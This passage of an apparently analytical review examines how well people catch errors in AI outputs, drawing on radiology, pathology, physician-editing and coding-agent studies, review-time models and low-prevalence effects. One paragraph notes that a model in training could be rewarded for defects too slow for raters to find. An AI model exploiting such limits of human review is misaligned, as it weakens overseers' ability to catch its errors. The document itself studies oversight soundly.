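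Having everyone judge the same cases with and without the AI avoids this problem. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) asked nine radiologists to look for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) in 20 brain scans. Each radiologist read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with a commercial AI system and once without. In ten of the scans, the system had marked something normal as an aneurysm. These were real mistakes by a product in clinical use, whereas Dratsch's suggestions were only presented as coming from an AI.

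The three residents had up to a year of experience in neuroradiology. When they worked without the AI, they were certain in 19 of 30 readings that the places it wrongly marked were normal. With the AI, they were certain in only 7. The number fell from 18 to 14 for the three board-certified general radiologists and stayed at 19 for the three neuroradiologists. The residents also recommended a follow-up MRI in 21 of the 30 readings with the AI, up from 9 without it.

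However, the residents also gained the most from the AI. The share of real aneurysms they found rose from 69% to 100%, while the neuroradiologists' share rose from 94% to 97%. On these figures, a hospital that withheld the AI from its residents to protect them from its false marks would miss more aneurysms. The claim that false marks do not sway the most experienced readers also rests on only three people. Kim and colleagues analysed the 30 readings at each level of experience as 30 separate pairs, though the readings came from three readers and ten false findings.

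The neuroradiologists may have held firm when Dratsch's most experienced readers didn't because the AI's mistakes were of a different kind. Half of the false marks were loops in a blood vessel, and most of the others were small normal widenings where a vessel branches, which a neuroradiologist can recognise by looking again. A BI-RADS category is more a matter of degree, so a second look may not settle it. This fits the view in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify.

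Kim and colleagues tested only false marks, but an AI system can also miss a disease. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a study in which the median reader's sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. The readers also spent less time looking at the cancer. Unlike a false mark, an omission doesn't draw an expert's eye to the place where the AI is wrong.

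In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), more experienced pathology experts also relied less on AI, as did those who had been more confident when working without it. The 28 trained experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. Wrong advice from the AI overturned a correct first judgement at a rate of about 7%.

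But low reliance is not the same as good detection. One common measure that Rosbach and colleagues describe, the weight of advice, divides how far a person moved by how far the advice was from their first estimate:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

A pathologist who first estimates 40%, sees the AI's estimate of 60% and settles on 55% has moved 15 of the 20 points toward the AI, a weight of 0.75. One who never moves has a weight of 0, whether the AI was right or wrong. An expert who ignores every suggestion therefore has no automation bias, but also gets no benefit from the AI. To measure detection, researchers have to report reliance on right and wrong advice separately.

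### Knowing the subject and still missing the defect

Three further studies concern text written by language models, which is closer to the reviewing most people now do. In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, described in Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 20 primary care physicians edited AI-written replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained a serious error. One had a typo in a drug's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID vaccination, and one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth responded to a child's signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as if they were a stomach bug.

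In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the 20 physicians missed the errors in about two-thirds of the flawed drafts on average. Between 35% and 45% of them sent each flawed draft unedited, and all but one sent at least one error to a patient. At least 13 physicians missed each error but at most nine sent the draft unedited, so at least four edited each draft and left the error in. Counting edits as evidence of careful review would therefore mislead a company.

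Every participant was a practising physician, so the study can't tell us how much worse other people would have done. But the physicians surely knew about ketoacidosis, and only five of the 20 flagged that draft. They would probably have done better if the patient's message had arrived without a draft, because they would have had to think of a diagnosis themselves. (The clinicians in *FindTheFlaws* also flagged fewer than half of the flawed answers.)

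Even physicians who have just worked out the right answer can abandon it after seeing an AI's answer. For *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) recruited 46 physicians in dermatology. Most were well past residency, and 20 had at least ten years of experience after it. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with passages from the guidelines or textbook it cited. They judged whether each passage supported the AI's answer and could then change their own.

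Overall, the AI helped, raising accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. The revealing cases are the 48 in which the physician was right and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 31 of these (65%), but the result depended heavily on what they thought of the citations:

| Physician's view of the citations | Kept the correct answer |
|---|---|
| None supported the AI's wrong answer | 23 of 25 (92%) |
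| At least one supported it | 8 of 23 (35%) |

So in 15 cases a physician knew enough to answer correctly but gave up the right answer after reading a citation that seemed to support another one. Chanda and colleagues suggest that the passages were often about the right disease or drug without proving the claim. Noticing that difference is a checking skill that years of practising dermatology may not teach. Physicians also rated the citations after seeing the AI's answer, so those who were already partly persuaded by it may have read the passages more generously. The researchers didn't vary the citations, so they can't separate these explanations.

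The third study, an emergency department audit, reports a difference by experience, but only for a single error. Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, had six physicians write discharge notes for 50 cases by hand and then, after an hour's break, edit AI drafts for the same cases. An audit of the drafts found one fabricated detail, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the one who didn't was the least experienced. If experience made no difference, the one physician to miss it would still be the least experienced one time in six. The physicians had also written up the same patients earlier that day, which most reviewers will not have done.

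### Does it help to know AI?

The evidence on whether familiarity with AI tools helps people detect defects is sparse and not encouraging. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on how AI affects doctors' reasoning, includes a trial in which a model's wrong advice still misled physicians trained in AI literacy. General warnings may not help much when a reviewer doesn't know which output is wrong. Knowing a specific weakness, such as a particular coding agent's tendency to mishandle refunds, might help more, but none of these studies tested that.

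Using a tool that is usually right may make people less likely to detect its errors. Kim and colleagues showed their readers five correct AI findings at the start, partly to build trust in the system, and Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions. A reliable tool builds trust in the same way over months of use. Long use may also make people worse at working without the tool. Sánchez cites a colonoscopy study in which doctors working unaided found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before AI became routine and in 22.4% afterwards. The study only compared results before and after, so other changes at the clinics could explain the drop.

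### Are experts safer?

In the studies that compared levels of expertise, the most senior people usually detected more errors or were better at resisting wrong suggestions. This supports giving them the most important checks, but the size of their advantage is uncertain.

The researchers' choice of errors can create or remove the experts' advantage. A test set like the science questions in *FindTheFlaws*, whose errors were meant to fool non-experts, almost guarantees that experts will do better. If the researchers kept only errors that had fooled a panel of experts, the gap would shrink. In both studies of radiology reports, medical staff or researchers inserted kinds of errors that experienced readers have seen many times. An AI system's natural mistakes may be less familiar to them.

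Experts also tend to decide what the right answer is. In the aneurysm study, two senior neuroradiologists set the reference standard, and the most reliable test, in which doctors inject dye into the arteries, was available for only one of the 20 scans. The neuroradiologists who took part were therefore scored against the opinion of others with the same training. If neuroradiologists in general misread a certain kind of vessel, the study would count the misreading as correct.

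Time is a less convincing explanation for the experts' advantage. Without the AI, the neuroradiologists averaged 154 seconds per scan and the residents 228, so the experts did better in a third less time. Easier material doesn't explain the advantage either, because every level read the same cases in both report studies and the aneurysm study. A company's own records could be misleading on this point, because seniors usually get the hardest work and could easily appear to miss more than juniors do.

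Senior staff are also freer to disagree with the AI. Two radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel obliged to follow up anything the AI marked, even if they doubted it, because of the legal risk. A resident has more to lose than a department head by overruling the software, and may defer to it despite suspecting that it is wrong. Some of what looks like poorer detection by juniors could therefore be caution. Asking people separately whether they suspect an error and what they would do about it, as in the EduPanel study, would show how much of the difference is due to caution.

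Two junior reviewers can't always replace one senior. In Shen's study, each resident found 45% of the errors. If two residents missed errors independently, a pair would find about 70%, roughly as many as one attending, but they would find fewer if they had the same habits. For dates, units and numbering, the average resident found only 23% of the errors. Even if no two residents ever found the same error, a pair would find at most 46% of these on average, well below the 77% found by a single attending.

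### Defects outside the reviewer's field

Checking an AI output often takes more than one kind of knowledge. For the billing program, it takes knowing how to read code and how refunds work, and one person may not know both. A programmer who has never handled accounts could assume the program skips refunds on purpose. An accountant would immediately object to a total of $50 after a full refund, but might not be able to find the cause.

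*Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026), a paper about groups of AI agents, included a very small pretest of errors meant to differ in difficulty. One programmer and two clinical psychologists looked for problems in a software specification without being told that it contained planted errors. Only the programmer noticed a security hole that would let an attacker send commands to the database. All three objected to the ethical problem, which was hidden surveillance with a buried way to opt out. A psychologist described it in full, while the programmer raised it only as a concern about the user's experience. Nobody clearly identified the third error, a contradiction between processing data immediately and processing it in batches. Three people are too few to prove much, but the pattern is what one would expect if expertise mostly helps with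 defects in the expert's own field.

People with different expertise also identify different kinds of error. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) compared how subject experts and a model developer labelled the faults in AI answers about scholarly papers. Of the 49 labels, 20 were used by both, 15 only by the experts, and 14 only by the developer. The developer focused on whether the model had extracted information properly, while the experts focused on scholarly quality and whether an answer would mislead a reader. Some of the difference is only in vocabulary, since the labels also included neutral or positive ones such as "no issues" and "accurate". But a reference standard built by only the experts or only the developer would probably omit some defects.

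No study of language-model output appears to have crossed reviewers' expertise with defects whose subtlety experts had graded beforehand. EduPanel varied the size of its planted errors, but everyone who took part was an expert. The crossing is needed to find out whether experts' advantage grows or disappears as defects become more subtle. Researchers could add the question to the logistic model for defective outputs:

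ln(p/(1 − p)) = a + b·E_j + g·S_k + h·(E_j × S_k) + u_j + v_k

Here p is the probability that reviewer j detects the defect in output k, E_j is the reviewer's expertise and S_k is the subtlety of the defect. As before, u_j and v_k stand for the remaining differences between reviewers and between outputs. If h is positive, expertise matters more for subtle defects, whereas if h is negative, experts and novices alike tend to miss the most subtle defects.

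The model uses odds (the chance of finding a defect divided by the chance of missing it) because differences in percentage points shrink when nearly everyone succeeds or fails. In Shen's data, the seniors' odds of finding an error were about three times the residents' odds for spelling and about 11 times for dates, units and numbering. These are types of error rather than grades of subtlety, but they show how much the value of expertise can vary with the defect.

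The same model can separate the three kinds of expertise if researchers measure each one instead of asking for years of experience. For the billing code, they could give every programmer a short quiz on refunds and charges, a proofreading test on an unrelated document, and a few questions about how much they have used coding agents. The model would then have a separate pair of terms for each score, with that score in place of E_j. The study would need many programmers with unusual combinations of scores, such as new recruits who check carefully and veterans who have never used an agent, because otherwise the three scores would rise together and the analysis couldn't separate their effects.

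## How detection depends on time and effort

A reviewer who knows everything needed to recognise a defect can still miss it by stopping too soon. The simplest account of how detection grows with time comes from Koopman's 1946 report on search for the US Navy, and Lijo applies it to people checking AI drafts. It assumes that a reviewer who hasn't yet found the defect is equally likely to find it in each further minute. If finding a defect takes κ minutes on average, the chance of having found it after V minutes is

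1 − e^(−V/κ)

With κ = 5, a reviewer finds 63% of defects in five minutes, 86% in ten and 95% in fifteen. In each additional five minutes, the reviewer finds 63% of the remaining defects.

Under this law, a patient enough reviewer finds everything, which is plainly too optimistic. A programmer who doesn't know that a refund should lower a member's total could stare at the billing function for an hour without objecting to it. We can allow for this by adding a ceiling a, the share of defects that the reviewer could ever find:

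a(1 − e^(−V/κ))

The ceiling is only an illustration, and nobody appears to have fitted this curve to people checking AI outputs. It is useful because it separates two reasons for missing a defect. More time helps a reviewer who is slow (a large κ) but does almost nothing for one who is blind to the defect (a low a). Take two invented reviewers:

| Time allowed | Slow reviewer (κ = 20, a = 1) | Partly blind reviewer (κ = 4, a = 0.43) |
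|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 22% | 31% |
| 10 minutes | 39% | 39% |
| 20 minutes | 63% | 43% |
| 40 minutes | 86% | 43% |

A company that tested both reviewers for ten minutes each would think them equally good. If it then gave each of them forty minutes, it would waste most of the second reviewer's time.

A study can tell them apart by using several time limits. If D(V) is the detection rate at V minutes, doubling the time gives

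D(2V)/D(V) − 1 = e^(−V/κ)

For the slow reviewer, 63/39 − 1 is about 0.61, so κ is about 20 minutes, and a can be calculated from the detection rate at either time limit. A third time limit is needed to check the curve's shape. A mixture of easy and very hard defects also produces a curve that flattens, so the study can only show that more time would not help within the range it tested. It should also compare detection at the same false-alarm rate, because people may become more or less willing to object the longer they look.

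### Evidence for a ceiling

Oestmann, Greene and colleagues (1988), in *Lung lesions*, tested how viewing time affects the detection of lung cancer on chest X-rays. Four observers viewed X-rays of 40 patients with subtle cancers, 40 with obvious ones and 40 healthy people, for a quarter of a second, one second, four seconds or an unlimited time. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, they detected 30% of the subtle cancers in a quarter of a second and 74% with unlimited time. For the obvious cancers, the figures were 70% and 98%. Observers with unlimited time therefore detected subtle cancers only slightly more often than they detected obvious ones in a quarter of a second.

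Even 74% overstates how many of the subtle cancers the observers saw. If they flagged 20% of the cancers they couldn't see, the same rate at which they flagged healthy people, they saw only about two-thirds of the subtle ones. On the other hand, observers with "unlimited" time chose when to stop, and some might have found more cancers if they had kept looking.

Searching longer doesn't seem to help much with mammograms, though. *Time course of perception and decision making during mammographic interpretation* (Nodine and Mello-Thoms, 2002) tested three mammographers and six trainees on 40 cases, half of them with a suspicious lesion. The mammographers found 71% of the lesions within 25 seconds, and the trainees found 46% within 40. If detection had no ceiling, the mammographers' figure would imply a κ of about 20 seconds, and they would have found 95% within a minute. Instead, further searching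 found few new lesions and increased the risk of error.

Eye-tracking shows why extra time does not prevent every miss. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, describes an experiment in which 13 radiologists looked for 157 small nodules in CT scans of the lungs. One looked near 100 of the nodules and reported 47. More time might have helped this reader find the 57 nodules they never looked near, but they also looked near 53 without reporting them. The reader who was best at recognising nodules looked near 124 and reported 103. On average, the radiologists searched about 27% of the lung tissue in a little over three minutes, and both kinds of miss were common.

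On ordinary chest X-rays, where the whole image is visible at once, failing to look seems to matter less. *Detection or decision errors?*, a study of early lung cancer, found through eye tracking that readers had looked directly at most of the nodules. A physical measure of each nodule's conspicuousness correlated poorly with how well readers detected the nodules. The equivalent for AI outputs is a programmer who reads the line that skips refunds but doesn't flag it.

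### When should a reviewer stop?

Since checking takes time that the reviewer could spend on something else, the sensible aim is to stop when another minute is no longer worth it. Lijo works out when that is. Suppose a share q of drafts is defective, a defect that the reviewer finds takes R minutes to repair, and one that escapes costs somebody C minutes later. If s is the chance of finding a defect in V minutes, each draft costs on average

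V + q·s·R + q·(1 − s)·C

minutes. One more minute of checking finds a defect with probability q·e^(−V/κ)/κ, and each find saves C − R minutes. The reviewer should stop when this expected saving falls to one minute, which happens at

V = κ ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(C − R)

If the defect rate is below q†, even the first minute isn't worth spending.

For example, suppose a defect takes five minutes to find and ten to repair, but ten hours to undo if it escapes. Then q† is 5/590, or about 0.85%. The best checking times are:

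| Share of drafts that are defective | Checking time | Share of defects found | Escape rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 97% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 0.5% |

The last column shows that the escape rate (the share of all drafts that are defective and pass review) doesn't change as the model improves from 30% defective drafts to 1%. The reviewer always stops when the chance that an undiscovered defect remains has dropped to q†, so a better model only lets them reach that point sooner. Each tenfold improvement saves 2.3κ minutes, or about 11.5 here. The escape rate falls only if the model becomes good enough that nobody should check its drafts, checking becomes quicker (interfaces that speed up error finding lower κ), or the stakes rise.

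Lijo's result assumes that each draft has at most one defect that matters, repairs always work, and reviewers raise no false alarms. It also assumes that reviewers know the true defect rate and spend the planned time on every draft, even after finding a defect. If they stop at the first defect instead, the escape rate is 0.60% when 30% of drafts are defective and 0.84% when 2% are, so the escape rate is slightly higher with a better model. If the chance of finding a defect changes during the search, the logarithmic formula no longer holds.

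I think the least realistic assumption is that detection has no ceiling. With a ceiling of a, the best checking time becomes κ ln(aq/q†), and the escape rate becomes q† + (1 − a)q as long as checking is worthwhile. If we use 74% from the X-ray experiment as a rough ceiling, the escape rate is 3.4% when 10% of drafts are defective and 1.4% when 2% are. A better model then does reduce escapes, because it makes fewer of the defects that the reviewer would never find.

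The formula is also consistent with AISI's suggestion that good raters decide quickly on very hard choices as well as very easy ones. With 10% defective drafts and the same costs, the best checking time rises from 12 minutes at κ = 5 to a peak of about 22 minutes at κ = 22. It then falls to zero at κ = 59, where a search is too unlikely to succeed to be worth starting. A reviewer who gives up quickly on the hardest outputs may therefore be acting sensibly, but will still miss the defects in them. In training, this would reward a model for defects that take longer to find than raters are willing to look.

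Reviewers often don't bear the consequences of an escaped defect. Suppose the reviewer in the example acts as if an escaped defect meant losing one hour instead of ten. Then q† is 10%, and if 10% of drafts are defective, they have no reason to check at all. A participant in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment said that the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would check a serious one more. An experiment that pays people a flat fee may therefore underestimate how carefully they would check work they were responsible for.

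In this model, underestimating the defect rate wastes more time than overestimating it. A reviewer who believes that 1% of drafts are defective when the true figure is 10% saves about 12 minutes per draft but lets through ten times as many defects. Once the time lost to those defects is included, the organisation is 33.5 minutes worse off per draft. Overestimating the defect rate tenfold wastes only about 7 minutes. To justify skipping review altogether, somebody would have to show that the defect rate is below 0.85%, which at 95% confidence means checking 352 drafts and finding no defects.

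Lijo tested some of these predictions on an AI reviewer rather than on people. The reviewer checked financial briefs that each contained nine figures, and it could look up the source of each figure. When Lijo limited the number of lookups, it caught 32% of planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three and 100% with nine. When it could choose how many figures to look up and knew the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, but in 96% of reviews it looked up either none of the figures or all of them. When Lijo told it that 3% of the drafts were wrong but the true rate was 30%, a wrong figure survived in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. People don't usually receive their costs in a prompt, so they may behave quite differently. The task also had no minimum rate of missed errors, because nine lookups covered every figure.

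### Thirty-six programmers and an unreliable agent

Dissanayake and colleagues, whose experiment included the billing program, measured how long people actually spend on AI-written code. The 36 programmers each completed six short Python tasks with an agent whose code was correct in two, visibly failed the automatic checks in two, and passed them despite a silent defect in two. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. The programmers fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable data:

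| Task | Silent defect | Fixed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merges back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |
| List who attended each class | Drops members from their second class | 3 of 12 | 7.3 minutes |
| Report each machine's status | Keeps the first reading listed, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 7.9 minutes |
| Order a waiting list | Keeps the first request listed, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 6.4 minutes |
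| Merge duplicate tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 | 10.1 minutes |
| Total a member's charges | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 6.1 minutes |

The programmers spent the least time on the billing task, where they did best, and over eight minutes on the class-times task, where all but one failed. More time probably wouldn't have helped much on the class-times task, because to expose the defect a reviewer has to think of testing two classes where one ends exactly when the next begins.

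The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

| How the attempt ended | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required automatic checks | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a generic way | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognising it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but failed to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Nearly everyone did some extra checking, so laziness explains few of the misses. The most common failure was generic checking, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. The programmers also recognised four defects that they couldn't repair, and counting these raises the detection rate from 39% to 45%.

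In the silent-defect tasks, the programmers averaged 10.8 minutes when they caught the defect and 5.8 when they missed it. This difference doesn't show that another five minutes would have let them catch the defects they missed. Someone who finds a defect then spends time correcting the code and testing it again. Careful people also take longer and find more. And a programmer who notices something odd will stay to investigate, so the suspicion causes the extra time.

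If everyone had been willing to search equally long, and the clock had recorded only searching, people who found the defect would have finished sooner because they could stop. They took five minutes longer, so the extra time must include something besides searching. Time and success were still strongly linked in a statistical model that accounted for repeated tasks by the same person. This makes general carefulness a less likely explanation, but the recorded times still include repair. Future studies could stop the clock when a reviewer first reports a defect.

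Confidence was a poor guide to misses. After each task, the programmers rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the solution met every requirement, and they gave a 4 or 5 in 79% of the misses (34 of 43). A company that gave a second review only to work rated 3 or lower would recheck nine of the 43 misses. Average confidence was above 4 on the class times task, where one programmer in twelve succeeded.

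Programmers' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.1 for caught defects and 3.5 for missed ones. Among the 16 programmers who caught one defect and missed the other, the rating was 0.93 points higher on average for the one they caught. But they gave these ratings afterwards, and having just found a bug probably makes people feel thorough. Typing was also a misleading sign of effort. When programmers fixed the defect, they spent 62% of their time not typing, compared with 43% when they didn't fix it, perhaps because they were reading and thinking.

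More skilled programmers also fixed more of the silent defects. Self-described beginners fixed 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced ones 57.1%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so these figures are rough. Experience with AI agents had no detectable relation to success.

The programmers improved from 28% in the first half of the session to 51% in the second. Between the halves, the researchers showed them how their first three solutions had done. The share who checked beyond the required minimum stayed at about 92%, while the share who recognised the defect rose from 31% to 54%, so they seem to have checked better rather than more often. However, part of the gain could come from practice or from having learned that the study contained traps (one participant said as much).

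A visible failure might also make people more alert. The programmers fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues read this as alertness that quickly fades, and call the evidence suggestive because the second group had only six people. But programmers who met the silent defect before any visible failure in that half of the session fixed about 40%, so if alertness had merely faded, the rate should have returned to that level instead of dropping to 9%. The correct task in between may have made people complacent, but six unlucky or less able programmers would produce the same result.

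### Assigning the time at random

An experiment that sets time limits avoids most of these problems, because careful people can't choose to take longer. No published experiment appears to have assigned time limits at random to people checking language-model output. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) comes close by asking people to judge AI answers of different lengths. Longer answers also take longer to read, so the effects of length and time are mixed together, and the paper recommends that future studies limit or record reading time.

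*Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) provides weak evidence that extra time may not be enough. Reviewers looked for scenes in AI-generated video advertisements that showed the product wrongly. Even those who spent at least 4.1 minutes on a 15-second advertisement without AI help marked only 35% of the scenes, while the majority verdict of reviewers who saw an AI's findings marked 65%. The check was exploratory, and review time was not randomly assigned. Some of the gap is also probably false alarms, because reviewers accepted 75% of the AI's findings about products, but only 46% of those findings were correct according to people who hadn't seen them.

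In a small randomised test, five radiologists each read 12 abdominal CT scans at their normal speed and a different 12, of similar difficulty, at twice that speed. They made major misses in 6 of 60 scans at normal speed and 16 of 60 at double speed. The published p-value is 0.032, but the calculation treats the 120 readings as independent, even though each radiologist made 24 of them. Four of the five radiologists did worse at double speed. If speed made no difference, at least four would do worse by chance about one time in five. The result is plausible, but it needs testing with more radiologists.

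The relationship between time and detection is much weaker in records from ordinary practice. In *Computed tomographic colonography*, a study of 4,862 bowel scans, radiologists who spent 16% longer on scans they judged normal had a detection rate only about 1% higher. This is consistent with the experiment, which made the same people hurry, because the faster radiologists in ordinary practice may also be more skilled.

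A similar experiment on AI review could use limits of 5, 10, 20 and 40 minutes. Each reviewer would check different programs under each limit, and different reviewers would check each program under every limit. The researchers should announce the limit in advance, because people search differently when they know they have only five minutes. They should also record how long people spend, because someone who stops after 8 of their 40 minutes has shown how long they are willing to search, not how much they could find.

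### Fatigue

Reviewers can also miss more defects as a long session goes on. Research on this decline began with radar operators in the Second World War, who detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes. Laboratory experiments have since found the same decline in many tasks, and psychologists call it the vigilance decrement. These findings led to rules that limit continuous work, such as breaks every 20 to 30 minutes for baggage screeners.

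Breast screening shows a different pattern. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) analysed the work of 360 specialists who read mammograms from over a million women in England. Their cancer detection rate did not change significantly as they read mammograms from 200 women in a row without a break of 20 minutes or more. Over the same stretch, the share of women they recalled for more tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms, and their reading time fell from 74 seconds per woman to 55.

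The order of the cases doesn't explain this. In half of the trial, two specialists read each batch in opposite directions, and both showed the same changes. Their d′ stayed about the same while their criterion rose, so they became more reluctant to flag anything rather than better at telling cancer from healthy tissue. Detection could still have declined, since at the lower end of the confidence interval, the odds of detecting a cancer would be about a fifth lower by the 200th woman. A Norwegian study of 148 radiologists, which Taylor-Phillips and colleagues discuss, found that detected cancers fell by about 5% and false alarms by 19% over the first 100 cases.

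Reading mammograms may be less tiring than watching radar because the image stays on the screen until the reader decides. The specialists also chose their own pace and breaks. Reviewing finished AI code is similar, but watching an agent act in real time is closer to watching radar, since a dangerous command may be visible for only a few seconds. Code review still differs from screening, because a programmer might check only a dozen programs in the two hours it takes to read 200 mammograms at the median of 36 seconds per woman. Reasoning about a dozen unfamiliar programs could be tiring in ways that reading mammograms isn't, and we can't tell from the screening results whether it is.

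Changes during a session can also distort the measurement. A re-analysis of six earlier radiology experiments found that readers took 9% to 23% less time per case as the session went on. In sessions of 60 to 100 cases, they also found less disease or raised fewer false alarms towards the end, though the shorter mammography sessions showed no such effect. If every reviewer sees the outputs in the same order, the defects near the end will seem subtler than they are. Giving each reviewer a different random order prevents this, and recording each output's position lets researchers measure how reviewers change during the session.

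## How rarity and expectation change what reviewers catch

As in imaging, researchers enrich test sets with defects because real work contains too few. If 1% of a coding agent's programs are defective, a reviewer has to check about 2,000 programs to see 20 defective ones.

Enrichment also greatly raises the share of flags that are right, which medical papers call the positive predictive value. Suppose reviewers flag 80% of defective outputs and 10% of clean ones. Out of 1,000 outputs:

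| Share defective | Defective outputs flagged | Clean outputs flagged | Share of flags that are right | Escape rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 50 | 89% | 10% |
| 10% | 80 | 90 | 47% | 2% |
| 1% | 8 | 99 | 7% | 0.2% |

At 1%, about 13 of every 14 flags send somebody to look for a defect that isn't there. If q is the share of outputs that are defective, H the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate, the predictive value is

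qH / (qH + (1 − q)F)

Researchers can use this formula to convert results from enriched samples to real conditions. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had radiologists give a second reading of mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. By their published counts, 56% of the breasts that the second readers judged suspicious had cancer. When the researchers reweighted the readings to a prevalence of 0.6%, the figure fell to about 3%.

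The conversion assumes that the radiologists would read in the same way if cancer were rare. There is good evidence that people don't.

### The low-prevalence effect

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search for targets in a simulated baggage check. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect.

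The effect may be even stronger for very rare targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game whose players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. However, the rare targets were different objects from the common ones, and some may have been harder to recognise.

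Rarity mostly changes the criterion: when targets are rare, people need more evidence before reporting one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found an average criterion shift of 1.8 standard deviations. The change in d′ was small and not statistically significant. The criterion shift was not reliably smaller for professionals than for novices. The true shift may well be less than 1.8, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had enough data to include.

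*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of baggage screening, reports that searchers also give up sooner when threats are rare, looking at fewer objects and deciding more quickly that nothing is there. Researchers who analyze only verdicts can mistake this for a stricter criterion, since someone who stops early also flags less. In code review, a reviewer with a stricter criterion would see the odd line about refunds and let it go, while one who gave up sooner would close the file before reaching it. To tell these apart, researchers have to record what reviewers looked at or how long they took, as well as their verdicts.

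Some misses are slips. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people who had got used to answering quickly could catch many of their misses when allowed to correct their last answer. A confirmation step after "approve" might catch similar slips in AI review. But Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, note that letting people correct their answers does not work for more difficult searches, which surely include looking for subtle defects.

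A stricter criterion can be sensible when defects are rare. For a reviewer with a d′ of 2 who considers misses and false alarms equally bad, the best criterion, c, rises from 0 to 2.3 when the share of defective outputs falls from 50% to 1%. The reviewer would then catch only 10% of defects. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best c is still 0 when 1% of outputs are defective. Stricter criteria are a problem in cancer screening and some AI review, where people grow more reluctant to flag things even though misses are very costly.

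### Mammograms in the clinic and in the laboratory

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested how rarity affects radiologists during their ordinary work. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the workflow of a hospital's screening service. This raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Each mammogram went to one of 14 radiologists, who believed it came from a real patient. Nine months after that phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session of about three hours.

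| | Clinic (about 1% with cancer) | Laboratory (50% with cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy women flagged | 20% | 27% |

The 15 cancers missed in the clinic were visible. All six laboratory readers found seven of them, and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

These rates give a c of 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the laboratory, so the radiologists were more reluctant to flag anything in the clinic. The d′ was also lower in the clinic (1.4 versus 1.8), and Chen and Howe take the data to mean that rarity reduces discriminability for mammograms. I don't think the data are strong enough to show this. The clinic's false-alarm rate comes from only 50 readings, and a true rate of 10%, at the edge of the 95% interval, would make d′ the same in both settings. In an earlier laboratory experiment that Evans and colleagues discuss, changing the prevalence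 did not change radiologists' AUC.

The radiologists in the laboratory also knew that they were in a study and that no patient depended on them. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful. That seems reasonable, but a three-hour session devoted to finding cancers may also focus attention more than a working day does. The evidence is also weaker than the p-value suggests, because their significance test treats the readings as independent, although six people read the same cancers in the laboratory.

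Suppose 10 of 1,000 women have cancer. With the laboratory rates, the formula predicts that 3.2% of flags are correct and about one cancer is missed. With the clinic rates, it predicts that 3.4% are correct and three cancers are missed. If the clinic rates are right, the laboratory results therefore give nearly the right share of correct flags but underestimate missed cancers by more than half. A company that used an enriched test to plan its code review could underestimate missed defects in the same way, even if it predicted the share of wasted follow-ups well.

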